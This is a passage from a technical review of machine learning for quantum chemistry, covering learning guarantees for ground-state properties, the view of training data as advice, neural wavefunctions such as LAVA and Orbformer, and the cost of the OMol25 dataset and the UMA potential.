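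Huang and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no other rule can do much better under the same assumptions, even on a quantum computer. But the lower bound comes from an odd system, a single spin whose direction depends arbitrarily on all m parameters. Their numerical tests needed far less data. Twenty examples gave good predictions for a chain of 51 atoms with two parameters, and 90 gave reasonable ones for a five-by-five grid of spins with random couplings.

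Later work explains part of the difference. In *Improved machine learning algorithm for predicting ground state properties*, Lewis, Huang and colleagues (2023) assumed that the layout of the spins is known and that each parameter affects only one small region. A local property then depends almost entirely on nearby parameters, so they wrote the prediction as a sum of local functions. This needs only log(n) × 2^polylog(1/ε) examples, where "polylog" means a power of the logarithm. The design is much like Behler and Parrinello's sum over atomic neighbourhoods, but with a proof. In *Predicting Ground State Properties*, Wanner, Lewis and colleagues (2024) removed the dependence on n and gave the first guarantee of this kind for a neural network. Che and colleagues treated systems with a small, fixed number of parameters and found that N need only grow as a power of 1/ε. In their tests on a spin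 chain, halving the error took four to five times as many examples.

### What happens without data

Proposition 1 of Huang and colleagues concerns algorithms that receive H(x) but no examples. Suppose such an algorithm ran in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, with random choices allowed. Suppose also that, for every smooth family of two-dimensional Hamiltonians with a constant gap, it computed the average direction of each spin to within a constant error, averaged over x. Then it could solve NP-complete problems in randomised polynomial time, which hardly any theorist believes possible.

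The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a magnet. Solving the puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Each variable becomes a branching line of spins, with couplings that lower the energy when neighbours agree. Where three lines meet, another term lowers the energy if the condition holds. The ground state is then a pattern of up and down spins that solves the puzzle. All energies are whole numbers, so the gap is at least 1, and a rough estimate of each spin's direction reveals the solution.

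In this construction H doesn't vary with x, so every training example already contains the solution and the learner only has to copy it. Huang and colleagues note that a version in which H does vary also works. The data helps because someone else has already done the hard part, a global search, and the result carries over to the rest of the family. In Chan's formula for the computation needed to find a ground-state energy, R is the number of starting states to try, and the data would remove the need for that search.

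Suppose an ordinary computer could produce the labels for these families in polynomial time. A program could then pick N random settings, compute their labels and apply the learning rule. Since N is polynomial for a fixed error, the whole program would run in polynomial time. It would receive no outside examples, so it would achieve what Proposition 1 rules out for algorithms without data. The labels for the hard families must therefore come from nature or from a very large computation.

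The same reasoning applies to the potentials that chemists train. DFT takes roughly cubic time, so computing polynomially many DFT labels and fitting a network to them in polynomial time is a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no external data. The network is much faster than DFT at each use, which is why Huang and colleagues recommend learning from simulations. But this speedup comes from amortising the labelling and training over many uses, and it doesn't make exponentially hard problems tractable.

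### Whether nature can supply the labels

Huang and colleagues caution that the training data could be difficult to obtain. They argue in their appendix that if measuring a modest number of ground states were enough to solve an NP-complete problem, preparing those states would have to be NP-hard. They don't expect any laboratory or physical process to do that efficiently. A real magnet with a hard problem encoded in it would probably get stuck in a higher-energy state as it cooled. They concede that Proposition 1 therefore doesn't usefully describe the power of data under realistic conditions, which leaves only the enormous computation for the very hardest families.

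Huang and colleagues use factoring to show that a middle ground exists. They construct a magnet whose ground state encodes the two prime factors of a large number. A quantum computer can find the factors with Shor's algorithm, prepare the ground state, and slowly change the parameters to reach the other members of the family. Measurements on these states serve as labels. An ordinary computer can learn efficiently from the labels but can't make the predictions without them, assuming that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. The family is, as they say, "contrived", but it shows that physically obtainable data can extend what an ordinary computer can do.

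Researchers have begun to train on labels of this sort. In *Learning ground state observables from quantum computing experiments*, Jaderberg, Shah and Jeon (2026) used a quantum processor to prepare approximate ground states of a two-dimensional magnet with up to 115 spins. Neural networks trained on the measurements accurately predicted the magnet's properties for new parameters, including some outside the training range and close to a phase boundary. The team presents this as a step towards data that classical approximations can't provide, so it doesn't yet demonstrate the theorem's advantage.

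### Training data as advice

Huang and colleagues remark that data can act as a restricted form of advice. Advice is precomputed help for an algorithm, and complexity theorists don't count the work of computing it. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an advice string of polynomial length. The algorithm must use the same string for all inputs of a given size.

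A training set is more restricted, because it must consist of sample inputs with their correct answers, but it can still be powerful. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a function of p input numbers with p² unknown coefficients. Each coefficient comes from a quantum process that is hard to simulate, so computing the function directly is hard. But because the function is quadratic in its inputs, a number of examples proportional to p²/ε² is enough to fit it to within an error of ε.

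Pérez-Guijarro (2024), in *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations*, proves that a training set is strictly weaker than free-form advice if a fast program picks the inputs at random. If someone may choose the distribution freely, the difference disappears. They could make an input appear twice as often when a certain bit of the advice is 1, and the learner could recover the whole string by counting inputs, without using the labels. The trick is artificial, but it makes precise the worry that the choice of which atoms to compute for a chemical training set can convey knowledge that isn't in any of the energies.

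Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that P/poly doesn't contain all of NP unless the "polynomial hierarchy", a tower of ever harder classes built on NP, collapses. If it doesn't collapse, no advice string of polynomial length, whatever its form, would allow a fast algorithm to solve every NP-complete puzzle of a given size. The learning theorem is compatible with this because each family of Hamiltonians gets its own training set, and solving one puzzle doesn't help with the next.

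### How far the theorem is from chemistry

The original guarantee bounds the average error over settings drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Reaction rates depend on transition states, which make up a tiny part of the energy surface and are underrepresented in standard training sets. A model could therefore have a low average error and still be badly wrong about transition states. Che and colleagues bound the largest error anywhere in the range, but only when the number of parameters is small.

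The restriction to one phase also excludes a lot of chemistry, including metals, which have no gap. When a bond breaks, states that were far apart in energy can come together, and the lowest states of FeMo-co are nearly equal in energy even at rest. The condition may be stricter than practice requires, since the test on 51 atoms worked with examples from three different phases. Che and colleagues' proof needs only continuity, not a gap.

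It is harder to judge whether molecules are local enough for the proof to apply. Huang and colleagues extend it to electrons hopping on a lattice, including the Hubbard model, but it fails if every orbital interacts with every other without any geometric constraint. Molecules fall between these two cases. Chan's argument from locality gives some reason to hope that a similar theorem holds for them, but it isn't a proof.

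The theorem works best for quantities whose size stays fixed as the system grows, such as the energy per atom, but chemists usually want a total energy difference to within 1 kcal/mol, however large the molecule. For a total energy, B grows in proportion to n. The exponent in the full version of the original bound is B²/ε, so the number of examples would grow at least exponentially with n. The bound of Lewis and colleagues would grow much more slowly, but still faster than any fixed power of n.

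### Are trained weights stored advice?

Sargsyan and Hsu's case for machine learning rests on the same idea of advice. They describe a trained network as a P/poly circuit, with its weights as the advice string, and compare it to Martin Hellman's 1980 method of breaking codes with precomputed tables. The comparison is apt, partly because building Hellman's tables takes about as much work as one exhaustive search, so the tables save work only if the codebreaker uses them many times.

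To show how much a network can store, Sargsyan and Hsu divide the estimated number of drug-like molecules, between 10³³ and 10⁶⁰, by the roughly 10⁷ parameters of a modern potential. They call the result, 10²⁶ to 10⁵³, a compression ratio. This ratio is a poor measure of what learning has achieved. The popular density functional B3LYP descends from a formula with three parameters, which its designer fitted to 116 data points. Dividing 10³³ molecules by three parameters gives a ratio about three million times higher than the network's. B3LYP is slower at each use, but the ratio doesn't account for speed. It doesn't measure accuracy either, since nobody has tested a potential on more than a tiny fraction of those molecules. The ratio does reflect that chemistry is very regular, as Sargsyan and Hsu say themselves, but conventional methods such as local coupled cluster also exploit that regularity.

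The hardness proofs concern the worst case, and real molecules may be easier. Sargsyan and Hsu acknowledge that this is an open question but argue that machine learning is the better bet either way. If real molecules are hard, compact conventional algorithms will fail and learning becomes necessary. If they are easier but have no simple formula, learning is an efficient way to find good approximations. As evidence that no simple formula exists, they cite the failure of fifty years of work on density functionals to produce a single best one.

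The second half of this argument is reasonable, but the first half conflicts with Proposition 1. If the molecules that matter were hard in the complexity theorists' sense, their labels would also be hard to compute, and a network would have no accurate labels to learn from. Citing P/poly doesn't help, because Karp and Lipton's result implies that even perfect advice probably can't cover all the hard cases. Sargsyan and Hsu propose using quantum computers to compute labels for difficult molecules. That could work for systems that, like the factoring example, are easy for a quantum computer and hard for an ordinary one, but not for QMA-hard systems.

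Sargsyan and Hsu's main precedent is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes very well even though the general folding problem is NP-hard. But AlphaFold2 learned from about 100,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, using proteins that had already folded physically. Sargsyan and Hsu describe today's quantum-chemistry databases as the analogous training signal, but most of the labels in them are DFT energies and forces, which ordinary computers produced in polynomial time.

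## Neural wavefunctions: from one molecule at a time to Orbformer

Training adjusts a neural wavefunction to lower its energy, so it doesn't require accurate labels for hard molecules. But the training is itself a hard calculation, and the first neural wavefunctions had to repeat it for every arrangement of atoms. *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (Foster, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) presents Orbformer, which shares much of this calculation between molecules.

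### Lowering the energy without knowing the answer

A molecule's exact states have energies E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, from the lowest upwards. Any trial wavefunction is a mixture of these states, and its energy is a weighted average of theirs. An average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it, so

E[Ψ] = ∫ΨHΨ / ∫Ψ² ≥ E₀

By the variational principle, if two trial wavefunctions describe the same molecule, the one with the lower energy is closer to E₀, and we can identify it without knowing E₀.

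The integrals run over the positions of all the electrons at once. Propane has 26 electrons, which makes 78 dimensions, far too many for a grid. Variational Monte Carlo estimates the energy by random sampling instead. It relies on a quantity called the local energy,

E_L(x) = HΨ(x) / Ψ(x)

where x is one set of positions for all the electrons. If a computer draws positions with probability proportional to Ψ(x)², the average of E_L over them is E[Ψ].

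For a hydrogen atom, which has one electron, the calculation fits on a few lines. Take the trial wavefunction Ψ = e^(−ζr), where r is the electron's distance from the nucleus and ζ is the only adjustable parameter. In hartree, the local energy is

E_L = −ζ²/2 + (ζ − 1)/r

With ζ = 0.9, the local energy varies with r and averages −0.495. With ζ = 1, the second term disappears and E_L is −0.5 everywhere, which is the exact energy. Similarly, as the average local energy of a large network falls towards E₀, the local energy becomes more uniform, which gives a way to check the result.

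### Antisymmetry and the Slater determinant

Ψ must also be antisymmetric, meaning that swapping any two electrons, along with their spins, reverses its sign. Without this condition, training would put all the electrons into the lowest orbital and produce an energy far below the real one.

A Slater determinant has the property built in. For two electrons in orbitals φ₁ and φ₂, it is

Ψ(x₁, x₂) = φ₁(x₁)φ₂(x₂) − φ₁(x₂)φ₂(x₁)

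Swapping x₁ and x₂ reverses the sign of Ψ, so Ψ is zero if both electrons have the same position and spin. For n electrons, one takes the determinant of a square table with a row for each electron and a column for each orbital. Swapping two electrons swaps two rows, which reverses the sign of the determinant.

An ordinary orbital depends on the position of one electron, so a single determinant describes poorly how electrons avoid one another. Full configuration interaction makes up for this by adding more determinants. In a neural wavefunction, each orbital depends on the positions of all the electrons. The determinant still changes sign correctly as long as one electron's row stays the same when the others trade places. Orbformer's wavefunction has the form

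Ψ(x) = e^J(x) × (det A₁ + det A₂ + … + det A₁₆)

where the network fills in the tables A₁ to A₁₆, and J gives Ψ the right shape where two electrons meet. The electrons can be anywhere in space, so there is no finite set of orbitals to choose or enlarge.

### One step of training

Each step of training has four parts:

1. Sample electron positions. The computer keeps hundreds or thousands of sets of positions and nudges each one at random. It always accepts a move that raises Ψ², and accepts any other move with probability Ψ(new)²/Ψ(old)². After enough moves, the positions follow the Ψ² distribution.
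2. Compute the local energy for each set. The kinetic energy requires second derivatives of the network with respect to every coordinate of every electron, which Foster and colleagues call a significant bottleneck.
3. Average the local energies to estimate E.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that lowers E. The gradient is twice the average of (E_L − E) ∇ln|Ψ|, so a step downhill makes Ψ smaller where the local energy is above average and larger where it is below.

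The computer then resamples from the slightly changed Ψ and repeats the process, often a few hundred thousand times.

### What each new molecule cost

Two networks published in 2020, FermiNet (David Pfau and colleagues) and PauliNet (Jan Hermann, Zeno Schätzle and Frank Noé), showed that the method could work for real molecules. Both were very accurate on small systems. FermiNet's total energy for a fluorine atom was only about 0.6 kcal/mol too high, according to figures collected in *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

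But each new molecule, and each new arrangement of the same molecule, required training a new network. Gao, Grutschus and colleagues (2026), in *Excited Pfaffians*, note that a single calculation may still take days on current hardware. At two days each, calculating 20 points along a breaking bond would occupy a machine for 40 days. In the break-even formula, this method needs no labels, but every use takes as much computation as a full training run, so there is no initial training to spread across later uses.

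Neural wavefunctions appear to scale better with system size than CCSD(T). *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the commonly cited figure that their computing time grows as the fourth power of system size, against the seventh power for CCSD(T). That figure is somewhat optimistic, because a larger molecule may also need a larger network to reach the same accuracy. Jiang and colleagues measured both effects on short carbon chains with alternating single and double bonds. With a fixed network size, computing time grew as the number of electrons to the power 2.1. When they enlarged the network to maintain chemical accuracy, the exponent rose to about 5.3. At that rate, doubling the length of the chain would multiply the computing time by about 39, compared with 128 for CCSD(T).

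### Larger networks and smaller errors

Enlarging a neural wavefunction used to bring disappointing gains because training tended to settle in a poor local minimum. Jiang and colleagues changed the training procedure with their Lookahead Variational Algorithm (LAVA), which first takes an ordinary training step to a temporary network. It then applies the Hamiltonian H to the old and temporary wavefunctions together and moves the network towards the result. Repeatedly applying H filters out the higher-energy states, much as the operator e^(−βH) does in Chan's argument about locality.

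With this training, the energy error followed a power law in the number of parameters, N_p:

E − E₀ = α N_p^(−β)

The constants α and β differ between molecules. For benzene, β was 0.52 when Jiang and colleagues measured the error against an energy derived from experiment, so a network four times as large had about half the error. They trained seven networks on benzene. The table's third column compares each network's energy with their extrapolated value of −232.2510 hartree, and the last column gives the variance of the local energy, meaning its average squared distance from its mean.

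| Parameters | Energy (hartree) | Above extrapolated value (kcal/mol) | Variance (hartree²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | −232.2321 | 11.9 | 0.367 |
| 0.55 million | −232.2399 | 6.9 | 0.197 |
| 0.95 million | −232.2442 | 4.3 | 0.130 |
| 2.9 million | −232.2469 | 2.6 | 0.070 |
| 7.1 million | −232.2488 | 1.4 | 0.046 |
| 11.3 million | −232.2495 | 1.0 | 0.033 |
| 22.6 million | −232.2503 | 0.5 | 0.023 |

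The extrapolation relies on an exact wavefunction having zero energy variance. Jiang and colleagues plot energy against variance for networks of different sizes, fit a straight line and read off the energy at zero variance. The hydrogen example suggests why a straight line is reasonable. Its energy error is (ζ − 1)²/2 and its variance is ζ²(ζ − 1)², so near the exact answer the error is about half the variance. In larger systems the slope is different, and the linear relationship has been observed but not proved in general.

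For seven small molecules, including nitrogen, ethene and ozone, the extrapolated total energies were within 0.0003 hartree (0.2 kcal/mol) of values derived from experiment. Total energies are a demanding test because most methods reach chemical accuracy only for energy differences, where much of the error cancels. On hydrazoic acid (HN₃), ordinary variational Monte Carlo with a network of default size was off by 2.7 kcal/mol.

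The benzene result is less secure than it looks from those numbers. A straight line through all seven points gives the published value, but a line through only the three largest networks gives an energy about 0.4 kcal/mol lower. That difference is larger than the 1 kJ/mol (0.24 kcal/mol) accuracy that Jiang and colleagues report across their tests. Chemical accuracy looks safe for this twelve-atom molecule, but the claim of 1 kJ/mol accuracy depends on which points are included in the fit.

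Each of these energies takes a lot of computation. LAVA's default settings use 300,000 training steps with 4,096 sets of electron positions in each, so one arrangement of one molecule involves at least 1.2 billion sets. Some of the large networks needed 400,000 or 500,000 steps, and the extrapolation requires several networks for every molecule. Jiang and colleagues ran the networks on A800 graphics processors.

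Stretched nitrogen is an interesting test because Chan found that coupled cluster needs far more computing there for each gain in accuracy. With LAVA, halving the error took roughly twice the computing time at every bond length. This supports Chan's conjecture that the work grows only as a power of 1/ε. However, this scaling is a rough estimate from a few network sizes on one molecule, with the error measured against LAVA's own extrapolated energies.

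Jiang and colleagues also applied LAVA to cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbon atoms that can flip between two rectangular shapes by way of a square one. The energy barrier to this flip is poorly measured. An experiment put it between 1.6 and 10 kcal/mol, while calculations ranged from 3 to 20. The paper's text reports a LAVA barrier of 9.2 kcal/mol, though the energies in its supplement give 9.4. The best coupled cluster result is 8.9, and the best result from a method that selects important determinants is 9.2. These three methods have different weaknesses, and their results agree to about half a kcal/mol.

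### One network for many molecules

LAVA still trains a new network for each arrangement of atoms. Orbformer instead takes the positions and charges of the nuclei as input, so a single set of parameters can describe many molecules. One part of the network produces a set of orbitals from the nuclei. Another part, a transformer (the design behind most language models), computes a description of each electron that depends on all the others.

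Foster and colleagues built locality into both parts. Each orbital starts on one atom and can spread only through messages between nearby atoms, and electrons influence each other less as they move apart. This lets Orbformer reuse what it learns about one fragment wherever that fragment occurs. In a test on octane and heptane, which differ by one carbon atom, the table entries for electrons near the shared end were identical. The network also learned, without being programmed to, to place exactly two tightly localised orbitals on each carbon atom, which chemists call core orbitals.

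Orbformer's locality is imperfect. If two molecules are very far apart, the energy of the pair should be the sum of their separate energies. A version of Orbformer with one determinant satisfies this exactly, but the working version with sixteen doesn't, because a sum of products generally can't be factored into a product of two sums, one for each molecule.

For pretraining, Foster and colleagues assembled 22,350 structures with up to 24 electrons, made from hydrogen, lithium, boron, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. A program generated the structures by randomly bending, stretching or breaking the bonds of ordinary small molecules. Between 20% and 45% of the structures in a sample were potentially strongly correlated, according to standard diagnostics. Training started with small molecules and moved to larger ones because each step is much faster with fewer electrons.

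| Phase | Structures | Steps | A100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Up to 10 electrons, bent or stretched | 200,000 | 320 |
| 1b | Up to 10 electrons, all distortions | 200,000 | 320 |
| 2 | All structures, up to 24 electrons | 400,000 | 4,000 |

Pretraining took about 4,640 GPU hours in total, or about twelve and a half minutes per structure. That is roughly two weeks on the 8 to 16 GPUs that Foster and colleagues used. Based on power consumption, they count one GPU hour as 68.6 processor-core hours, which makes pretraining equivalent to about 318,000 core hours, close to what computing the labels for the magnesium potential took.

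The pretrained network is only roughly accurate for most molecules, so Foster and colleagues recommend always fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning Orbformer means running the same training loop on the structures of interest, with no need for the new labels that a machine-learned potential would require. The team usually fine-tunes on all the structures of one reaction together. The largest molecule they fine-tuned on was a chain of 13 carbon atoms with 106 electrons, more than four times as many as in any pretraining structure.

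### A reaction and five breaking bonds

In the simplest Diels-Alder reaction, ethene and butadiene join to make cyclohexene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists long debated whether the two new bonds form simultaneously or stepwise. At the 46-electron transition state, Orbformer's activation energy for the simultaneous route converged almost exactly to the measured value of 25.8 kcal/mol. Its energy for the stepwise route was about 9.9 kcal/mol above the measured value, which agrees with the current view that the bonds form together. Its overall reaction energy was within 1 kcal/mol of experiment.

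Of the conventional wavefunction methods compared, only multireference coupled cluster matched the measured barrier. Multireference methods start from a combination of determinants instead of a single one, which makes them suitable for modeling bond breaking. But the coupled cluster result matched only with a small set of orbitals or an artificially restricted set of starting configurations, so the agreement was probably partly luck.

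Orbformer's agreement with experiment also depends on other calculations. The positions of the nuclei came from an earlier multireference study. To turn the measured heats of activation into electronic energies, Foster and colleagues subtracted vibrational and thermal effects computed with the density functional B3LYP. An error in those corrections could hide an error in Orbformer or make an accurate result look wrong.

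Foster and colleagues compared Orbformer's accuracy and computing time with those of several density functionals, CCSD(T) and multireference methods. They simulated breaking one bond in each of five molecules, with 18 to 48 electrons, and computed the energy at 20 points along each path. Orbformer matched or beat the best available trade-off between accuracy and computing time on every molecule. It was also the only method that consistently reached chemical accuracy, and its error kept falling as training went on.

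Training all 20 points together was about 20 times more efficient than training a separate network for each, which is nearly the most that sharing could save. The additional gain from pretraining depended on how closely the molecule resembled the pretraining set:

- Ethane, which is in the set, reached chemical accuracy about 16 times faster.
- 1-propanol, which is somewhat larger than anything in the set, reached it 6 times faster.
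- L-alanine, which has twice as many electrons as the largest structure in the set, reached an error of 5 kcal/mol 8 times faster, but reached 1 kcal/mol only about 10% faster.

These results affect how many bond-breaking curves must be computed before pretraining saves more GPU time than it uses. Suppose each curve would take 1,000 GPU hours without pretraining. The savings would cover the 4,640 hours of pretraining after five curves if every molecule behaved like ethane, but only after about fifty if every molecule behaved like L-alanine.

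The comparison has some weaknesses. Foster and colleagues ran the multireference methods with automatic settings, limited to ten electrons in ten orbitals, because that is what a typical user might do. An expert could probably get better results. No measurements exist along most of these paths, so the reference energies came from long runs of neural wavefunctions. These had a different design from Orbformer for ethane and formamide, but for the three larger molecules they were a version of Orbformer trained separately at each point. At the ends of the paths, where conventional methods are reliable, the same procedure agreed with published bond energies to within about 1 kcal/mol. In the middle, where strong correlation matters most, Orbformer and its reference could share an error.

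### Whether sharing changes the answer

Conventional first-principles methods start each calculation from scratch. Foster and colleagues argue that a first-principles method does not have to do this. They say that sharing computation between molecules is harmless if it changes how fast a method reaches its solution but not the solution itself.

In principle, Orbformer meets this condition. Fine-tuning lowers the energy of the target molecule under that molecule's own Hamiltonian, and the pretraining structures don't appear in the calculation. The variational principle also holds for any initial parameters. A machine-learned potential has no such safeguard against errors in its labels.

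In practice, people stop fine-tuning before it has fully converged, so the pretraining set still affects the result. Foster and colleagues tested this with two copies of Orbformer, one pretrained on their own large set and one on TinyMol, a small set from earlier work. After the same amount of fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on TinyMol was more accurate on TinyMol's test molecules. The other copy was more accurate on lithium cyanide, since TinyMol contains no lithium. Two chemists with the same computing budget but different pretraining sets could therefore publish different energies for the same molecule.

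Incomplete training always makes a total energy too high. But chemists need energy differences, which can be wrong in either direction. If the reactants resemble the pretraining set and converge fully while the transition state's energy stays 2 kcal/mol too high, the barrier will also be 2 kcal/mol too high, and the predicted reaction will be nearly thirty times too slow at room temperature. If the reactants' energy has the larger error instead, the barrier will be too low and the predicted reaction too fast.

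A bad start may still affect a neural wavefunction after long training. Most earlier neural wavefunctions were first trained to imitate an approximate solution from Hartree-Fock theory, which uses a single determinant. When Foster and colleagues left out this stage in a test on methane, one of the network's sixteen determinants quickly became dominant and remained so until training ended. The final energy was no better than that of a network with only one determinant. They solved the problem by adding a penalty that keeps all sixteen in use. The test shows that such a network's starting point can change its final result, but it isn't evidence that pretraining leads Orbformer to the wrong solution.

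Two other tests are more reassuring. Foster and colleagues trained one network on 38 arrangements of nitrogen, and another on the same 38 plus ten of ethene, a very different molecule. With the total number of training steps fixed, adding ethene raised nitrogen's total energy by only about 0.13 kcal/mol and didn't change the shape of its energy curve. They also fine-tuned one network on eight chain molecules with 6 to 13 carbon atoms. The energies rose almost linearly with chain length, deviating by around 1 kcal/mol, so the small molecules apparently didn't converge before the large ones.

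Fine-tuning also still takes a lot of computing. The settings specify 32,000 training steps shared among ethane's 20 structures, and 500,000 steps for L-alanine. Calculating the final energy takes another 6,000 sampling steps per structure, so even a perfect pretrained network would need some computing for every new arrangement of atoms.

Falcioni, Orlova and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking simulacra AI's Quantum Accurate Synthetic Data Generation for Chemical Sciences*, add that published comparisons often don't account for the similarity between successive samples. If the electrons take ten steps to reach a fresh arrangement, 6,000 steps contain only about 600 independent samples. They report that their company's proprietary sampling method makes Orbformer 15 to 50 times cheaper to use. That figure deserves caution because the company was testing its own product, but the point about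 correlated samples is standard statistics.

### Checking an energy without an experiment

A user can also check the variance of the local energy. If Ψ is exact, HΨ = EΨ, so the local energy is the same everywhere and its variance is zero. A large variance therefore shows that Ψ is still wrong, without needing a measurement or a more accurate method for comparison. Most DFT results include no comparable warning. Foster and colleagues describe the variance as a built-in indicator of uncertainty.

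Turning the variance into an error bar is harder. An inequality that George Temple proved in 1928 gives a strict lower limit on the true energy:

E₀ ≥ E − V / (E₁ − E)

Here V is the variance and E₁ is the energy of the next state up. The inequality holds as long as E is below E₁. For the largest benzene network, V is 0.023 hartree². If E₁ − E were 0.2 hartree, the inequality would guarantee only that the energy is within about 73 kcal/mol of the truth, which is far too loose to be useful. The straight-line extrapolation gives a more useful error estimate of about 0.5 kcal/mol, but without a guarantee.

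The variational principle provides a different check, because a correctly computed energy can't be below the true one, apart from sampling noise. Jiang and colleagues used LAVA to compute the energy of a chlorine atom with no measured input. The result was about 1.5 kcal/mol lower than the accepted value, which came partly from measurements. Since the sampling noise was far smaller than this difference, they concluded that the accepted value was too high. They found the same for the other atoms in chlorine's row of the periodic table.

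This check requires a plain average of the local energies. Foster and colleagues found that a few extreme values could distort that average, so they gave outliers less weight. This is statistically sensible, but the resulting estimate no longer has a strict variational guarantee.

Neither check can show whether the network is solving the right equation. The variance can be zero even if the nuclei are in the wrong arrangement or the Hamiltonian leaves out relativistic effects. It can also be zero for an excited state instead of the ground state, because every exact state has a uniform local energy.

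This problem has occurred in calculations on ozone. Near the transition state between its ordinary bent form and a proposed ring-shaped form, several states have almost the same energy. When Jiang and colleagues restricted the electrons to singlet states, in which all the spins cancel, a network of default size produced a mixture of two of them. A larger network produced only the lower state, whose energy was about 3 kcal/mol below that of the mixture. The variance can reveal a mixture, since a mixture of states with different energies isn't an exact state. But the variance shrinks as the two energies approach each other, making the mixture harder to detect.

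### Several states at once

Computing the lowest few states together reduces the risk of mistaking one for another. It also gives chemists the excited states, which determine how molecules absorb light. Exact states don't overlap, meaning the integral of Ψ₀Ψ₁ over all electron positions is zero. A computer can therefore train several wavefunctions at once, lowering all their energies while penalising any overlap.

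The overlap is difficult to estimate by sampling. The computer can draw positions from state s and average the ratio Ψ_t/Ψ_s, but this ratio becomes enormous wherever Ψ_s is near zero. With a fixed total number of samples, the noise also grows with the number of states. Gao and colleagues instead pool the samples from all the states, so positions that are rare in one state still appear if they are common in another. The quantity they average is bounded, and the number of samples no longer has to grow with the number of states.

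They also let the states share almost the whole network. They replace the determinant with a Pfaffian, a related antisymmetric formula that allows more orbitals than electrons. All the states use the same orbitals and differ only in a small table that sets how those orbitals combine. The idea comes from Hartree-Fock theory, which makes a new state by choosing different orbitals from the same list.

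The computing time for Gao and colleagues' method grew as the number of states to the power 0.14, so doubling the number of states made the calculation take about 10% longer. With an earlier method, natural excited states, computing time grows as the fourth power, so doubling the number of states makes the calculation take 16 times as long. For a molecule of two carbon atoms, Gao and colleagues matched the earlier method's accuracy with less than 1/200 of the computing, while covering twelve states instead of eight. Where the energies of two states cross, their method also gave better ground states than methods that compute only the ground state.

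A single network of this kind can cover several molecules as well as several states, but the savings apply to structures included in its training. Gao and colleagues note that neural wavefunctions have had less success with structures outside their training data, but don't address the problem. Orbformer's need for fine-tuning is an example of this problem.

Orbformer can't replace a machine-learned potential in a simulation that needs 10⁸ energies. Foster and colleagues expect its main large-scale use to be labelling training data for a much faster model, such as a potential for reactions that break bonds. The computation would then be amortised twice, first in the wavefunction's pretraining and again in the potential. For now, Orbformer handles only uncharged molecules made of seven light elements, which rules out ions and metal clusters like the one in nitrogenase.

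## OMol25 and UMA: the cost of a universal potential

A machine-learned potential is fast enough for long simulations, but someone must first compute the labels used to train it. The technology company Meta computed labels on a very large scale for OMol25, a dataset of molecules, and combined it with four other datasets to train UMA, a universal potential. The published figures for the molecular labels and for UMA's training are detailed enough to estimate how much UMA must be used before it saves more computation than the labels took.

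### From positions to energy and forces

UMA takes in the elements and positions of the atoms, together with the total charge and the number of unpaired electrons, and returns an energy. Like Behler and Parrinello's 2007 network, it adds up one contribution per atom. Behler and Parrinello described each atom's neighbourhood with formulas they had designed by hand. UMA learns its own description through message passing:

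1. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that depends on its element.
2. Every atom receives a message from each neighbour within 6 Å. The message depends on both atoms' lists and on the distance and direction between them.
3. Each atom adds up its messages and uses the total to update its list.
4. After several rounds, a small network converts each list into an energy, and the program adds up the energies.

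The small version, UMA-S, has four rounds, so information can travel up to 24 Å, and the medium version, UMA-M, has ten. But information can travel this way only if there are atoms in between to pass it on. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a molecule 7 Å above a catalyst's surface, which the model treats as if it didn't interact with the surface. Extra training data can't always make up for a design that is too simple. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) points out that with a single round, each atom receives information only from its nearest neighbours, however many examples the network trains on.

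The force on atom j is the downhill slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position:

F_j = −∂E/∂r_j

If moving an atom 0.01 Å to the right raises the energy by 0.5 meV, the force on it is 50 meV/Å to the left. A program can obtain all the forces at once by differentiating the network's predicted energy. Some potentials predict the forces separately. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is two to three times faster. But separately predicted forces may not match the slope of any energy surface, so a simulated molecule can gain or lose energy without a physical cause. UMA-S and UMA-M predicted forces separately only in the first stage of their original training.

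Rotating a molecule must leave its energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. UMA is an equivariant network, which means it has this rule built in. Its lists contain arrows as well as plain numbers, and the arrows turn with the molecule. A network can also learn the rule from rotated copies of its training examples. Bigi and colleagues estimated that this would take about 20,000 copies if the energy surface changes noticeably over about 0.1 Å. Learning that the energy doesn't depend on where a crystal sits would take about a million copies for a cell 10 Å wide, and learning that it doesn't depend on the order of 30 neighbours would take 30!, or about 10³². So a network can reasonably learn rotations, but designers build in the other two rules.

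Learning the symmetry from rotated copies takes more training but no new DFT calculations, because the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with the structure. The largest network that Bigi and colleagues trained this way, PET-OAM-XL, has 730 million parameters. It practically tied with the best openly available equivariant model on a standard test of predicting which crystals are stable.

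*Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) shows that a potential's computing time can stay constant as the number of chemical elements grows, so a universal potential doesn't have to be slow.

### 6.6 billion core-hours of labels

The OMol25 training set contains 140,641,161 DFT calculations. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, put the computing time for the whole release at 6.6 billion processor core-hours, equivalent to nine months on a million cores. That total is about 2,400 times what the DMRG calculations on FeMo-co used and about 20,000 times the estimate for Orbformer's pretraining.

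The structures in OMol25 have between 2 and 350 atoms, averaging 50, and cover the first 83 elements. They include pieces of proteins and DNA, metal complexes, battery electrolytes and molecules in the middle of reactions. Charges range from −10 to +10, and some systems have up to ten unpaired electrons. Earlier collections consisted mostly of small, neutral organic molecules. Some of the starting structures come from experiments, but all the energies and forces come from DFT calculations.

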